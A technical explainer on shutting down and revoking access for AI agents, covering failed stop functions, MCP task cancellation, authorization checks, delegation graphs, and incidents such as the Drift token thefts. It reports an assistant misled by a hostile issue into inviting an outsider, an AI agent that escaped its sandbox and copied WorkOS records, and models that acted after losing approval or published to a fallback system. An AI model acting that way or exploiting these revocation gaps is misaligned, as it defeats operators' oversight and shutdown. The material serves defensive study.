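| Step | What it ends | What may continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the program that runs the model | New decisions by the model and new calls from that program | Jobs at other services; other programs with the same credentials |
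| Revoke the credentials | New requests with those credentials, once each service acts on the revocation | Jobs that services have already accepted; agents with their own credentials |
| End the work | Queued and running jobs, and tasks the agent passed to others | The effects of anything that has already happened |

Even the first step, stopping the agent, is hard to get right. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists what should happen when a harness, the program that runs a model and carries out its tool calls, is stopped. No new tool or model request should start, open approval requests should close, and helper agents should stop. The paper lists these requirements as tested, though one stop test failed once in ten runs and the researchers found no cause. It is still an open question whether the model later receives an accurate account of the stop. In one recorded fault, a stop closed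 an approval request and the model then received the message "denied, do not retry", although nobody had denied the request.

### Work that carries on elsewhere

If the assistant scheduled an email reminder for Thursday, the calendar's mail program will send it then with the vendor's own credentials. The assistant needed its token only to schedule the email. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that withdrawing an approval may invalidate a queued message. But the message will still go out unless the mail program checks the approval before sending it.

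A call can also be in progress when an administrator revokes the agent's access. The calendar server might check the token, spend two seconds looking up the guests' addresses and then save the meeting. If the administrator revokes the token during those two seconds, the server may still save the meeting.

Retries can extend those seconds to hours. When a service doesn't reply, a lost reply looks the same as a failed request, so many programs send the request again. A queue that retries for a day using its own credentials can repeat the assistant's request long after the revocation. If the original request succeeded, the retry may create a second meeting.

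The assistant may also have passed part of the job to a sub-agent, such as a booking agent that reserves rooms. If the booking agent has its own credentials, it can keep reserving rooms after the assistant has stopped.

Revocation doesn't delete data the agent has already retrieved. After an issue tracker starts rejecting an assistant's API key, the text of issues the assistant has read is still in its context and perhaps in logs and caches. Another agent that reads the same cache can use that text without contacting the tracker.

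### What cancelling an MCP task does

If the calendar server supports MCP's Tasks extension, it can run the job of moving 200 meetings as a task. When the client sends `tasks/cancel`, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires the server to acknowledge the request, but the server "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task's status may stay "working" after the acknowledgement and later change to "completed". The client may delete its record of the task as soon as it has sent the request. An assistant could therefore tell the manager that it had cancelled the job while the server was still moving meetings.

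This design makes sense because a server may have passed the work to another system that it can't interrupt, or the work may already be too far along to stop. According to Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, the November 2025 version returned the task's state in response to a cancellation, but the July 2026 version now returns only an acknowledgement.

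The July version also removed `tasks/list`, which let a client list tasks. Vaswani explains that without sessions, servers had no natural way to limit the list to one caller's tasks. To cancel everything the assistant started, an administrator now needs each task's identifier, either from the assistant's storage or from the server's operator. The assistant can't cancel its own tasks once its token stops working, because `tasks/cancel` needs a valid token like any other request to a protected server.

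### How often stop functions failed in tests

Developers usually build agents on a framework that provides functions for pausing, cancelling and timing out a run. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks: LangGraph's Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The test programs contained no language model, so any failure came from the framework.

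| Function | Failure | Frameworks that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause for approval | Another action took effect while the framework waited for a decision | 5 of 5 |
| Resume after approval | The framework repeated an action it had already completed | 2 of 5 |
| Cancel, with the tool on a separate thread | The action took effect after the caller saw the cancellation | 5 of 5 |
| Cancel, with an asynchronous tool | The action took effect after the caller saw the cancellation | 1 of 4 |
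| Time out | The action took effect after the caller saw the timeout | 3 of 6 |

The totals differ because not every test applied to every framework. CrewAI, for example, asks for human review only after a tool has run, so it has no pause to test. It passed the timeout test only because it didn't report the timeout until the late action had finished.

Khan then ran four models on LangGraph, 300 times each. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an action took effect during the approval pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek for none. The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, because Khan chose three tasks that had often triggered the failure before. In a separate test on customer-service tasks, models mostly made changes one at a time, which doesn't trigger the failure. Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, including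 a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to completion after its user had cancelled it. These reports show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but they don't measure how often it occurs.

Khan's fix, SoundGate, is a separate program that must approve each action before it takes effect. It holds actions while a person decides, and blocks rejected or cancelled actions and repeats of completed ones. With SoundGate, no action got through during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. It also blocked every failure in the framework tests, and added about a millisecond to each change.

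SoundGate works only if every action passes through it. It also can't recall a request it has released. If it released the request to move 200 meetings before the administrator cancelled the run, the calendar server would have to stop the job.

### Checking authority when an action takes effect

The calendar server could stop the job partway if it checked the assistant's authority again before moving each meeting. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a general rule of this kind, called commit-time authorization. The commit is the last moment at which a service can still withhold a change. At that moment, the service must have a justification that meets five conditions:

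- The approval is still in force.
- The facts it depended on, such as the version of a document, haven't changed.
- Any steps that had to come first are complete.
- The approval covers this exact action on this exact target.
- Nobody has cancelled the branch of work that is making the request.

A single justification has to meet all five conditions. Suppose the manager approves an invitation, a colleague edits it, and the manager approves the new version but then withdraws that second approval. The original approval is still in force and the new version is current, so a service that checked those two facts separately would send the invitation, even though no approval in force covers the new version.

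The service must check the justification and make the change in a single indivisible operation, so that a revocation can't fall between them. This is harder when one company manages approvals and another runs the calendar. For this case, Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, has the approval service issue a single-use reservation for the exact action, which the calendar uses up when it makes the change. A reservation can outlive the approval behind it. If it lasts τ seconds and each company's clock is within ε seconds of the correct time, the calendar can still act on it for up to

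*τ + 2ε seconds.*

A 30-second reservation with clocks accurate to one second could therefore remain usable for 32 seconds. Ending access immediately would require a way to revoke the reservation itself, or for the two services to coordinate at the moment of the change.

The problem has already occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro found 17 security advisories for Cursor, Claude Code and the agent program OpenClaw, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the product did something its user's approval didn't cover. In the other five, an approval stayed valid after something relevant had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

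An agent could also stop on its own if it learned that its approval no longer held. To test this, Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks on local test services, with a prompt that stated the authorization rule. Partway through, he withdrew an approval or changed a fact that the approval depended on. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorized change when the service itself didn't check.

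| Model | No signal | Notice sent to the model | Tool for checking status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(The totals for Fable 5 leave out runs that Anthropic's API refused.)

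Notices worked well for the three stronger models. A status tool helped much less, mainly because most models seldom used it. GPT-5.6 checked it after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, but Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 12. Most of Qwen's failures with notices happened because it sent the change before a notice could arrive. A notice is also only text, so an assistant misdirected by a hostile issue may ignore it.

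When the service checked authority itself, no unauthorised change got through. That result was guaranteed, since the service and the scoring used the same rule. The check also refused no legitimate changes in these tests, which is a more useful result. In separate timing tests, the check added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

An agent that is refused one action can still take others it has permission for. In a coding test, GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 fixed bugs and then tried to publish the code after losing permission to do so. Without a permission check, all 12 runs published to the live system. With the check, none did, but in 11 of the 12 runs the agent published instead to a test system, for which it had separate permission.

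### Permissions that end with a subtask

An administrator has less to revoke if an agent's permissions end when the agent no longer needs them. Coding agents often keep broad access for a whole task, even when they need a particular file for only a few minutes. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes Portico, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and grants narrower, temporary permissions.

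In the paper's example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to two files. It starts with access to one of them, plus a test file and the command that runs the tests. When it needs the other file, it requests access from Portico, which checks the request against rules written for the task and issues temporary handles for reading and editing that file. Once the tests pass, Portico withdraws the handles by removing them from the options the model receives and rejecting any later attempt to use them.

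Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. Both completed the same tasks. Afterwards, Portico rejected all ten attempts to reuse an old permission, while the other version allowed all ten. Hiding some actions from the model also seemed to reduce wasted attempts. Portico blocked 67 proposals when some actions were hidden and 84 when the model could see every possible action. It let no forbidden action through in either case.

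These were small, controlled tests, and someone has to write the rules for each task. Portico also handled one request at a time. In a system that handles several at once, it would have to check the handle again immediately before each action, or a call it had already permitted could finish after the permission ended. Anything the agent has already read from the file also stays in its context after the permission is withdrawn.

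### Revoking one link between agents

When agents delegate to other agents, an administrator who revokes one agent's access has to decide which others should lose theirs. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) treats the agents as a graph in which each link passes authority from one agent to another. In this graph, an agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted source.

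Suppose the support team has its own assistant, and both assistants use a shared search agent. The release manager's assistant also uses a booking agent run by an outside supplier. The graph has five links:

- company → release assistant
- company → support assistant
- release assistant → search agent
- support assistant → search agent
- release assistant → booking agent

The administrator removes the link from the company to the release assistant. VERA's rule is

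*agents that lose access = agents reachable before the removal − agents still reachable after it.*

| Agent | Path that remains | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release assistant | None | Loses access |
| Support assistant | Company → support assistant | Keeps access |
| Search agent | Company → support assistant → search agent | Keeps access |
| Booking agent | None | Loses access |

Revoking everything downstream of the removed link would be simpler, but it would also stop the search agent, which the support team still needs. If the company could revoke only agents on its own systems, it could not revoke the supplier's booking agent.

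An agent can also keep its access when a company removes several links at once but its software calculates the effect of each removal separately. Suppose the company cuts off both the release assistant and the support assistant. The search agent has a path through each, so removing either link alone leaves it with the other path. Neither calculation identifies the search agent as losing access, so it keeps its access even though both paths are gone. The software has to remove both links before it checks which paths remain. Separate calculations missed at least one agent in about 21% of 39,991 sets of links from randomly generated graphs.

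Liu and colleagues also recorded 500 runs of test workflows in LangGraph and replayed the delegations under different revocation methods. In 320 cases, the agent at the end of the removed link had another source of authority. VERA kept all 320 agents working, while revoking everything downstream stopped all of them. Across 1,960 removals, the downstream method revoked exactly the right agents 35.7% of the time. VERA was right every time, but only because the study used VERA's own rule to define the right answer. The researchers designed the workflows, so the percentages don't show how often real companies would face these errors.

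Agents' operators sign each link, so the other services can check for themselves which agents should lose access, without relying on the administrator's result or asking a central server. In the prototype, this check took about half a second for a graph of 2,000 agents, and a service does it once per revocation rather than on every call.

VERA's rule assumes that either assistant's authority is enough for the search agent. If the agent needed authority from both, it should have stopped after the revocation. VERA also doesn't deliver the revocation to the services that have to enforce it, or determine what happens to a search that the release assistant had already requested and the search agent may still be running.

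### When has all the work under a revoked authority ended?

Zhu and Wang call their answer root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant of authority, here the company's approval of the release assistant. Only work that depends on this approval has to end, so the support assistant can continue working.

Under their definition, an approval is quiescent when:

- every service where it could have an effect now refuses new actions under it
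- each service has a receipt for every relevant action it accepted earlier
- every remaining job, message and credential that depended on it has either ended or moved to another valid approval.

They propose a procedure for reaching this state and proving it:

1. A central ledger marks the approval as retired, after which nobody can use it to issue or extend credentials. The ledger also fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages still travelling between them.
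2. Each service puts up a fence, a rule that refuses any later action under the retired approval. An action can still get through between the ledger entry and the fence, and the service must then issue a signed receipt for it.
3. Each service finds its queued jobs, scheduled triggers and delegated credentials that depend on the approval. It ends them or moves them to another approval.
4. A coordinator matches every message between services to one outcome: accepted, refused or expired.
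5. A verifier combines the services' signed reports and gives a verdict.

The fourth step is necessary because separate reports can all be accurate and still miss pending work. For example, the calendar may report an empty queue just before it sends a message to the booking agent, and the booking agent may report an empty inbox just before that message arrives. Neither report includes the message, but it can still lead to a reservation.

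In the third step, the search agent can keep working on the release assistant's request only if the system makes a new decision that the support assistant's authority covers that search. The search also can't become any broader. Without these limits, the release assistant's work could continue merely because the support assistant also authorises it.

The verdict is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". "Not quiescent" means the verifier has found something still active, such as an open job. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory. If a service never responds, the verdict stays "indeterminate" however long the administrator waits.

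Zhu and Wang prove that the verifier never wrongly reports quiescence if nine assumptions hold. Two more are needed to guarantee that it eventually reports quiescence. The hardest assumptions to meet in practice are probably that the list of services is complete, that every action passes through a service that can refuse it, and that each service can find all its affected work. An acknowledgement of `tasks/cancel` isn't enough evidence of quiescence, and MCP doesn't require servers to put up fences or issue receipts. With most current MCP servers, the verifier would probably have to return "indeterminate".

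The researchers tested a prototype on one computer in 17 cases. Seven involved an attempt to carry out an action that the agent had scheduled before the shutdown.

| What the controller did | Cases | Late action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Received an acknowledgement of cancellation | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Retired the approval without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Retired the approval and put up a fence | 2 | Refused in both |
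| Did both, followed by a restart or an attempt by an out-of-date process | 2 | Refused in both |

All 17 cases ended as the researchers had specified. A separate checking program confirmed every result and rejected all 44 records that they had deliberately falsified. But the prototype contacted no outside service, and its actions were only entries in a file. The tests show that the software follows the procedure and that the fence is what stops a late action, but not whether a calendar vendor could find all its affected jobs or how long a shutdown across several companies would take.

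### Effects that no revocation can undo

Cancelling a meeting doesn't make an outsider forget the details of a security bug they have already read in the invitation. Zhu and Wang exclude such disclosures from their guarantee, along with physical consequences and any change that a service accepted before its fence was in place. Commit-time authorization doesn't cover information already disclosed either.

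Some changes can be reversed, but only by new actions. The company can move the 200 meetings back, refund a payment or restore a deleted file from a backup. Somebody has to authorise these actions, and they may not undo every effect. Moving a meeting back doesn't help a guest who has already changed a flight, and a refund doesn't recover the payment fee.

Revoking access can't retrieve copied data, but the company can sometimes make the data less useful, for example by replacing a leaked API key or fixing a security bug whose details leaked. It can't do the same for leaked customer records or trade secrets. Even if a recipient promises to delete them, the company usually can't check that no copies remain.

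## In what order should access be withdrawn from a stopped or compromised agent?

Shutting down the release manager's assistant takes an administrator about ten steps, and doing them in the wrong order can undo earlier work. If the administrator stops the assistant's process first, the identifiers of its unfinished calendar tasks may disappear with its context. An intruder who still controls a laptop will also get any new tracker key the administrator puts on it. No published experiment seems to compare one order with another, so a procedure has to be based on published guidance and incident reports, and on judgement where those are incomplete.

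### Planned retirement and compromise

If nothing has gone wrong and the company is replacing the assistant with a newer product in January, the old assistant can finish its work. NHIMG recommends handing live work to the successor, or to a person, before revoking anything. Kovrr, a vendor of risk-management software, gives a similar order, which is to freeze new work, let running jobs finish, redirect requests that still arrive, and then revoke the credentials. An assistant that was moving 200 meetings would finish moving them before it lost its token.

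The danger in a planned retirement is that nobody completes the last steps, because nothing seems urgent. Pillar Security's *Untracked Agent Decommissioning* gives the example of a company that drops a pilot agent but leaves its identity, MCP connections and nightly task active for months.

After a compromise, the administrator should block the assistant at once, even if that leaves 120 meetings moved and 80 where they were, because letting it continue may give the attacker time to finish too. Preventing a leak of security bug details, which nobody could take back, matters more than avoiding a half-moved calendar that somebody can repair.

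The administrator often won't know yet whether the agent is compromised. FSI Agent Governance, a community playbook last updated in January 2026, treats emergency suspension and permanent retirement as separate decisions. After a suspension, staff have 24 hours to inform the person responsible for AI governance and assess what data the agent exposed. They have seven days to find the cause and decide whether to repair or retire the agent. Suspending first suits doubtful cases because the administrator can lift the suspension if it turns out the manager did ask for the outside guest.

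Kovrr suggests asking, before anything goes wrong, whether stopping the agent would lock out a person. Stopping the release assistant would lock out the manager if the calendar's vendor can suspend only the manager's whole account. The company would then have to choose between leaving a suspect assistant connected and leaving the manager without a calendar on release day.

### The Drift token thefts of August 2025

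Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to find sales leads. Customers gave it OAuth tokens for their accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. According to the incident notices on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder got into the GitHub account of Salesloft, Drift's owner, in March 2025, and later reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Between 8 and 18 August, the intruder used them to copy customers' Salesforce data, mainly to find passwords and access keys. More than 700 organisations were affected, according to *When Your Agent Crosses Multiple Independent Systems, Who Vouches for It?* (Kolhe, 2026).

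On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for the Drift application, BeyondMachines (2025) reported. That was the right target, since a surviving refresh token would have restored access. But it came 12 days after the first theft and two days after the last known one, and it didn't deal with everything the intruder had:

- The intruder had also taken tokens for Drift Email, which connected to Google accounts, and had used them on 9 August. Google confirmed this only on 28 August, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce. Google then revoked those tokens and disabled the connection, according to the security blog ToolsLib.
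- Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys. Salesloft told them to revoke these keys themselves, at each service.
- The stolen records contained secrets of their own. Kolhe lists 104 API tokens among the data taken from Cloudflare, and revoking Drift's tokens had no effect on those. Google Cloud advised customers to search for exposed secrets and replace any they found.

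Drift's customers found out at different times. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, learned of the problem on 23 August, disconnected Drift and invalidated its tokens without waiting for more details. Cloudflare heard the same day. Elastic was not told it was affected, but it investigated anyway and found that the intruder could have reached one email account through Drift Email.

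Kolhe, who leads product strategy for Okta's agent business, blames the delay on the lack of a shared way to pass a revocation from one organisation to another. Okta sells tools for this. A shared signal on 20 August would have come too late to stop the known Salesforce thefts, though it would have given Cloudflare three more days to replace its own tokens.

Salesloft's first notice also asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce immediately. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, later dated the end of the intrusion to 5 September, when Salesloft took Drift offline. Salesforce had disabled the Drift connection some days earlier, but customers who reconnected promptly may have put new tokens into a system the intruder could still enter. Salesloft said at the time that it saw no continuing malicious activity, so perhaps nobody took the new tokens. Securing Drift before reconnecting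 it would still have been safer.

FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* describes a later case of the same pattern, a breach that the sales-intelligence company Klue detected on 12 June 2026. Attackers reached customers' data at Salesforce, HubSpot and Gong.

### OpenCode and WorkOS in October 2026

OpenCode makes a coding agent and runs an optional hosted service, Console, where teams can save their API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. On the night of 16 October, an intruder reached an old system, which may have exposed those keys. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that the next morning OpenCode emailed the affected users, 1.4% of Console's total, to tell them to revoke their keys at each provider.

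The warning was fast, but each key kept working until its owner acted. Deleting a key only from Console would not have disabled it at the provider. A spending limit in Console wouldn't have helped either, because a thief would send requests straight to the provider. Some users reported charges they hadn't run up, the largest of them $1,700. OpenCode hasn't confirmed that anyone copied or used a key, or said when the unauthorized access began, so users can't be sure how far back to check their bills.

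The intruder at WorkOS was an AI agent that had escaped its isolated environment while a security researcher was running benchmark tests. It found an internal WorkOS sales tool that was open to the internet and got in with a predictable credential that developers had meant for local testing. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) dates the first access to 25 October and the bulk copying of records to 30 October. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system on 30 October, after the copying had ended.

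WorkOS took the tool off the public internet the same day. By 31 October it had secured the tool's authentication, revoked or replaced the credentials for connected services, and restricted access to all its internally developed tools. The agent ran on somebody else's system, so WorkOS couldn't stop it and could only close off what it was using. A forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs. The only evidence that the researcher has deleted the data is the researcher's own statement.

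| | Drift | OpenCode Console | WorkOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What had to be revoked | OAuth tokens, API keys, secrets in stolen records | Keys for AI providers | Credentials for connected services |
| Who revoked it | Salesloft, Salesforce, Google and customers | Each user, at each provider | WorkOS |
| First known misuse to first revocation | 12 days | Unknown | 5–6 days |
| Discovery to notice | Same day for a general request to reconnect; 3 days for Cloudflare | Less than a day after the intrusion | 3 days |
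| Main gap | Drift Email, customers' own keys, early reconnection | No central revocation of the keys | 5 days without detection |

With Drift's Salesforce tokens and at WorkOS, the known copying had ended before anyone revoked access. Noticing the intruder a week earlier would have mattered much more than an hour's difference in token lifetime.

### A procedure for the compromised assistant

Suppose the company's log shows that the assistant followed a hostile issue and invited an outsider to Friday's meeting, and the administrator can't tell what else it did. A reasonable order would be:

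1. Block new calls. Set the company's gateway to refuse the assistant, ask the calendar's vendor to suspend the connection, and take the laptop off the network without turning it off. The last part is necessary because the tracker server on the laptop may not use the gateway.
2. Copy the evidence: the assistant's logs and context, its configuration file, and a list of its connections and unfinished tasks. Ask the calendar and tracker vendors to keep their logs.
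3. Revoke the calendar's refresh token and the approval behind it, along with any refresh token from the identity provider. Delete the API key at the tracker.
4. Disable the assistant's client registration at the authorization server, so that nobody can reconnect through it.
5. Stop the assistant and the tracker server on every machine. Have the calendar's vendor end the tasks and scheduled jobs on the list, and have the operators of any sub-agents do the same.
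6. Remove both servers from the configuration files, including backups and copies on other laptops.
7. Notify the connected services and anyone outside the company who takes instructions from the assistant.
8. Test that the old credentials fail.
9. Create a new identity, with a new tracker key, if the company still wants an assistant.

A second person should start sending notices while the first is still blocking calls, because recipients may need to protect themselves. If the administrator can't set up a block within a few minutes, revocation should come first, even if some evidence is lost. A tracker key that somebody may have copied must also be revoked immediately.

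Evidence is copied early because repairs can destroy it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends isolating an agent's harmful data and recording what the agent derived from it before deleting anything. The derived material may include summaries, cached plans and saved skills. The survey acknowledges that the studies it cites motivate its rollback requirements but don't prove them.

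An administrator who revokes credentials before ending tasks depends on the vendor to stop the job of moving 200 meetings, because `tasks/cancel` needs a valid token. In a planned retirement, the assistant should cancel or finish its tasks while its token still works. In a compromise, however, keeping the token valid for this purpose also keeps it valid for the attacker.

The tracker key appears twice because deleting a key and replacing it are separate decisions. In a planned retirement, the company can create the new key, switch other programs over, and then delete the old one without interrupting anything. After a compromise, it should delete the old key first and accept that programs sharing it will fail. It should not issue the new key until the machine that will hold it is clean.

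| Step | What supports it |
| --- | --- |
| Block new calls | WorkOS did this on the day it found the intrusion; the benefit is unknown because the bulk copying had ended |
| Copy evidence before stopping processes | Survey advice; WorkOS needed its logs to confirm the researcher's account |
| Revoke refresh tokens and approvals | The way OAuth works, and Salesloft's response |
| Disable the registration | The way OAuth works; Salesloft changed its client keys to prevent re-entry |
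| End processes and tasks | Laboratory tests in which cancelled work still took effect |
| Delete keys at the service that issued them | The OpenCode breach, where removing a key from Console left it valid |
| Clean configuration files | The way clients start servers; no test or incident here |
| Notify others | The delays after the Drift thefts, and the law of agency |
| Test old credentials | Industry advice, without measurements |
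| Issue new credentials last | The risk from early reconnection to Drift; otherwise judgement |

So most of the individual steps have some support, but the order is largely judgement.

### How a surviving approval restores access

Suppose the administrator stops the assistant at 10:00, deletes the tracker key and cleans the configuration files, but forgets to revoke the approval at the calendar's authorization server. By 11:30 the last access token has expired and the calendar's log shows no new activity. On Monday the manager gets a clean laptop and reinstalls the assistant, which restores its settings, including the refresh token, from a backup. Because the approval is still valid, the assistant exchanges the refresh token for a new access token and can write to the calendar again without the manager seeing a consent page.

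Disabling the client's registration would normally block that exchange, but any approval that nobody revoked could start working again if someone later re-enables the client to resolve a complaint. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revoking an agent's access from de-provisioning the agent, which means permanently removing its identity and everything attached to it. If a compromised identity is only revoked, it may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems.

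Revoking the approval but leaving the registration active isn't enough either, because the manager could approve the assistant again.

Another reason to revoke a token before disabling the client that holds it is that OAuth's standard revocation request has to come from that client, and an authorization server may refuse the request if the client is disabled. A refusal doesn't matter if the server has an administrator's page for revoking approvals, or if revoking the client also ends its connections.

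### Notice to people outside the company

Revoking an assistant's credential doesn't notify anybody that it has stopped acting for the company. In agency law, revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but the agent may still have apparent authority if the principal (the person it acts for) gave an outsider reason, through the principal's own conduct, to believe the agent was authorized. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of US law, apparent authority lasts until that belief is no longer reasonable. The principal can therefore still be bound by the agent's dealings with someone who has had no notice of the revocation.

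Suppose the assistant has booked rooms with the same conference venue for a year. The administrator revokes the assistant's access on Monday, but a leftover job at the booking agent confirms another room on Tuesday. If nobody has told the venue that the assistant can no longer make bookings, the venue may have a good claim to its fee even though every credential was revoked correctly.

How courts would apply this to an AI agent is less certain. The Restatement treats a computer program as a tool of its user rather than as an agent in the legal sense. That may not help the company, because the booking could then count as the company's own act. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian decision that rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That case wasn't about revoked authority,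 so it doesn't settle the venue's claim.

Blycha and colleagues argue that protocols such as MCP can show that an agent had technical authorization, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They propose registering agents as legal objects tied to identified people or organisations, and having software check the applicable rules each time an agent acts. Before accepting a booking, a venue using such a system might be able to find out that the assistant's authority had ended. Until such systems are common, the company has to send notices.

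A useful notice would give the name the assistant acted under, the time its authority ended, the requests to refuse, and a person to contact about bookings in progress. The company should keep proof that each notice arrived. Automatic signals between identity systems can reach the calendar's vendor if both sides support them, but they won't reach the venue's booking desk.

### Testing and proving that the assistant is finished

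To test the shutdown, the administrator can try each old credential where it used to work. The calendar server should reject the access token, the authorization server should reject the refresh token, and the tracker should reject the API key. New connections under the old client ID should also fail. NHIMG also recommends checking that no alternative credential still works.

A refusal can be misleading if the emergency block is still in place, because the gateway may be rejecting a call that the calendar itself would accept. At least one test should therefore bypass the gateway. The tests should also continue for longer than the services cache their answers. If the old refresh token still works, the test will have created a new access token, which the administrator also has to revoke.

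*Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), an individual draft at the IETF, distinguishes between a control instruction's receipt, enforcement, and observed effect. For the assistant, the vendor's acknowledgement shows receipt, and a record that the approval is inactive is evidence of enforcement. A refused test call is an observed effect, but it shows only that the credential used was refused at that moment.

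Even a full set of refusals doesn't show that all the assistant's earlier work has ended. Moon Lee's *From Revocation to Closure* (2026), a technical note from the RISU Institute, addresses this wider problem. Zhu and Wang describe its method, Bounded Agent Closure, as checking submitted evidence against a closure specification declared in advance. The evidence covers four areas, which for the release assistant might include the following:

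| Area | Evidence for the release assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Authority | The calendar's authorization server has no active approval, and the tracker rejects the old key |
| Execution | No process, task or sub-agent is still working for the assistant |
| Commitment | Every booking or reminder that a service accepted is complete, cancelled or in somebody else's charge |
| Operational state | No configuration file, memory store or inventory still treats the assistant as active |

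If the calendar vendor shows that the approval has ended but provides nothing about a reminder set for Thursday, the evidence on commitments is incomplete. A company that checked only credentials would miss this gap. The method only verifies evidence, so someone still has to stop the reminder. It also depends on a good specification. If nobody lists the manager's second laptop, the evidence can satisfy every condition while the assistant is still running there.

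Zhu and Wang mention another system, AID-Guard, that handles requests already in progress with similar caution. If a service accepted a request before the revocation, AID-Guard treats the outcome as unresolved until it has a final result or proof that nothing happened.

Sometimes the company can't determine whether the assistant still has jobs pending. Suppose the calendar's vendor provides no list of unfinished jobs, no way to refuse late actions, and no expiry time. Every reply the company can get today would be the same whether no jobs remain or a delayed job will cancel a meeting on Thursday. Zhu and Wang prove that no checker with only this evidence can be both safe and complete. It must either risk declaring the assistant finished while a job is pending or never declare it finished, even when no jobs remain. The company has to get better evidence from the vendor or record that part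 of the shutdown as unresolved.

An agent can also influence a company after all its technical work has ended. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that retired AI systems can go on affecting people's decisions and trust, and proposes a decommissioning protocol to make such effects easier to trace and review. For example, staff might keep using a list of release priorities that the assistant drew up from a hostile issue. Checking that the assistant's credentials no longer work wouldn't reveal this, so someone should also review what it produced.

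### Returning access under a new identity

If the company wants the assistant back, it should register a new client, obtain a new approval with only the necessary scopes, and create a tracker key that no other program uses. Re-enabling the old client would be quicker, but the company couldn't then readily use the logs to tell the repaired assistant from a thief using overlooked credentials.

NHIMG recommends keeping a "tombstone" for the old identity. This is a record in the access and monitoring systems that makes later calls fail and shows which retired agent they came from. Any attempt to use the old client ID then becomes a warning that a copy survives.

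After the Drift thefts, access came back in stages. Salesforce (2025) restored its connections with Salesloft's other products on 7 September, after Mandiant had validated Salesloft's repairs, but left Drift disabled. Drift returned on 16 September, and its connections to other companies' services followed gradually. By then, Salesloft had replaced credentials, shortened sessions on its internal systems and reduced privileges.

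The release assistant could return in the same way, first with permission to read the tracker and later with permission to write to the calendar. It shouldn't automatically inherit the old assistant's memory. If the old assistant saved the hostile issue's instruction as a note for future releases, the new one could read that note and follow it, even though its credentials are new.
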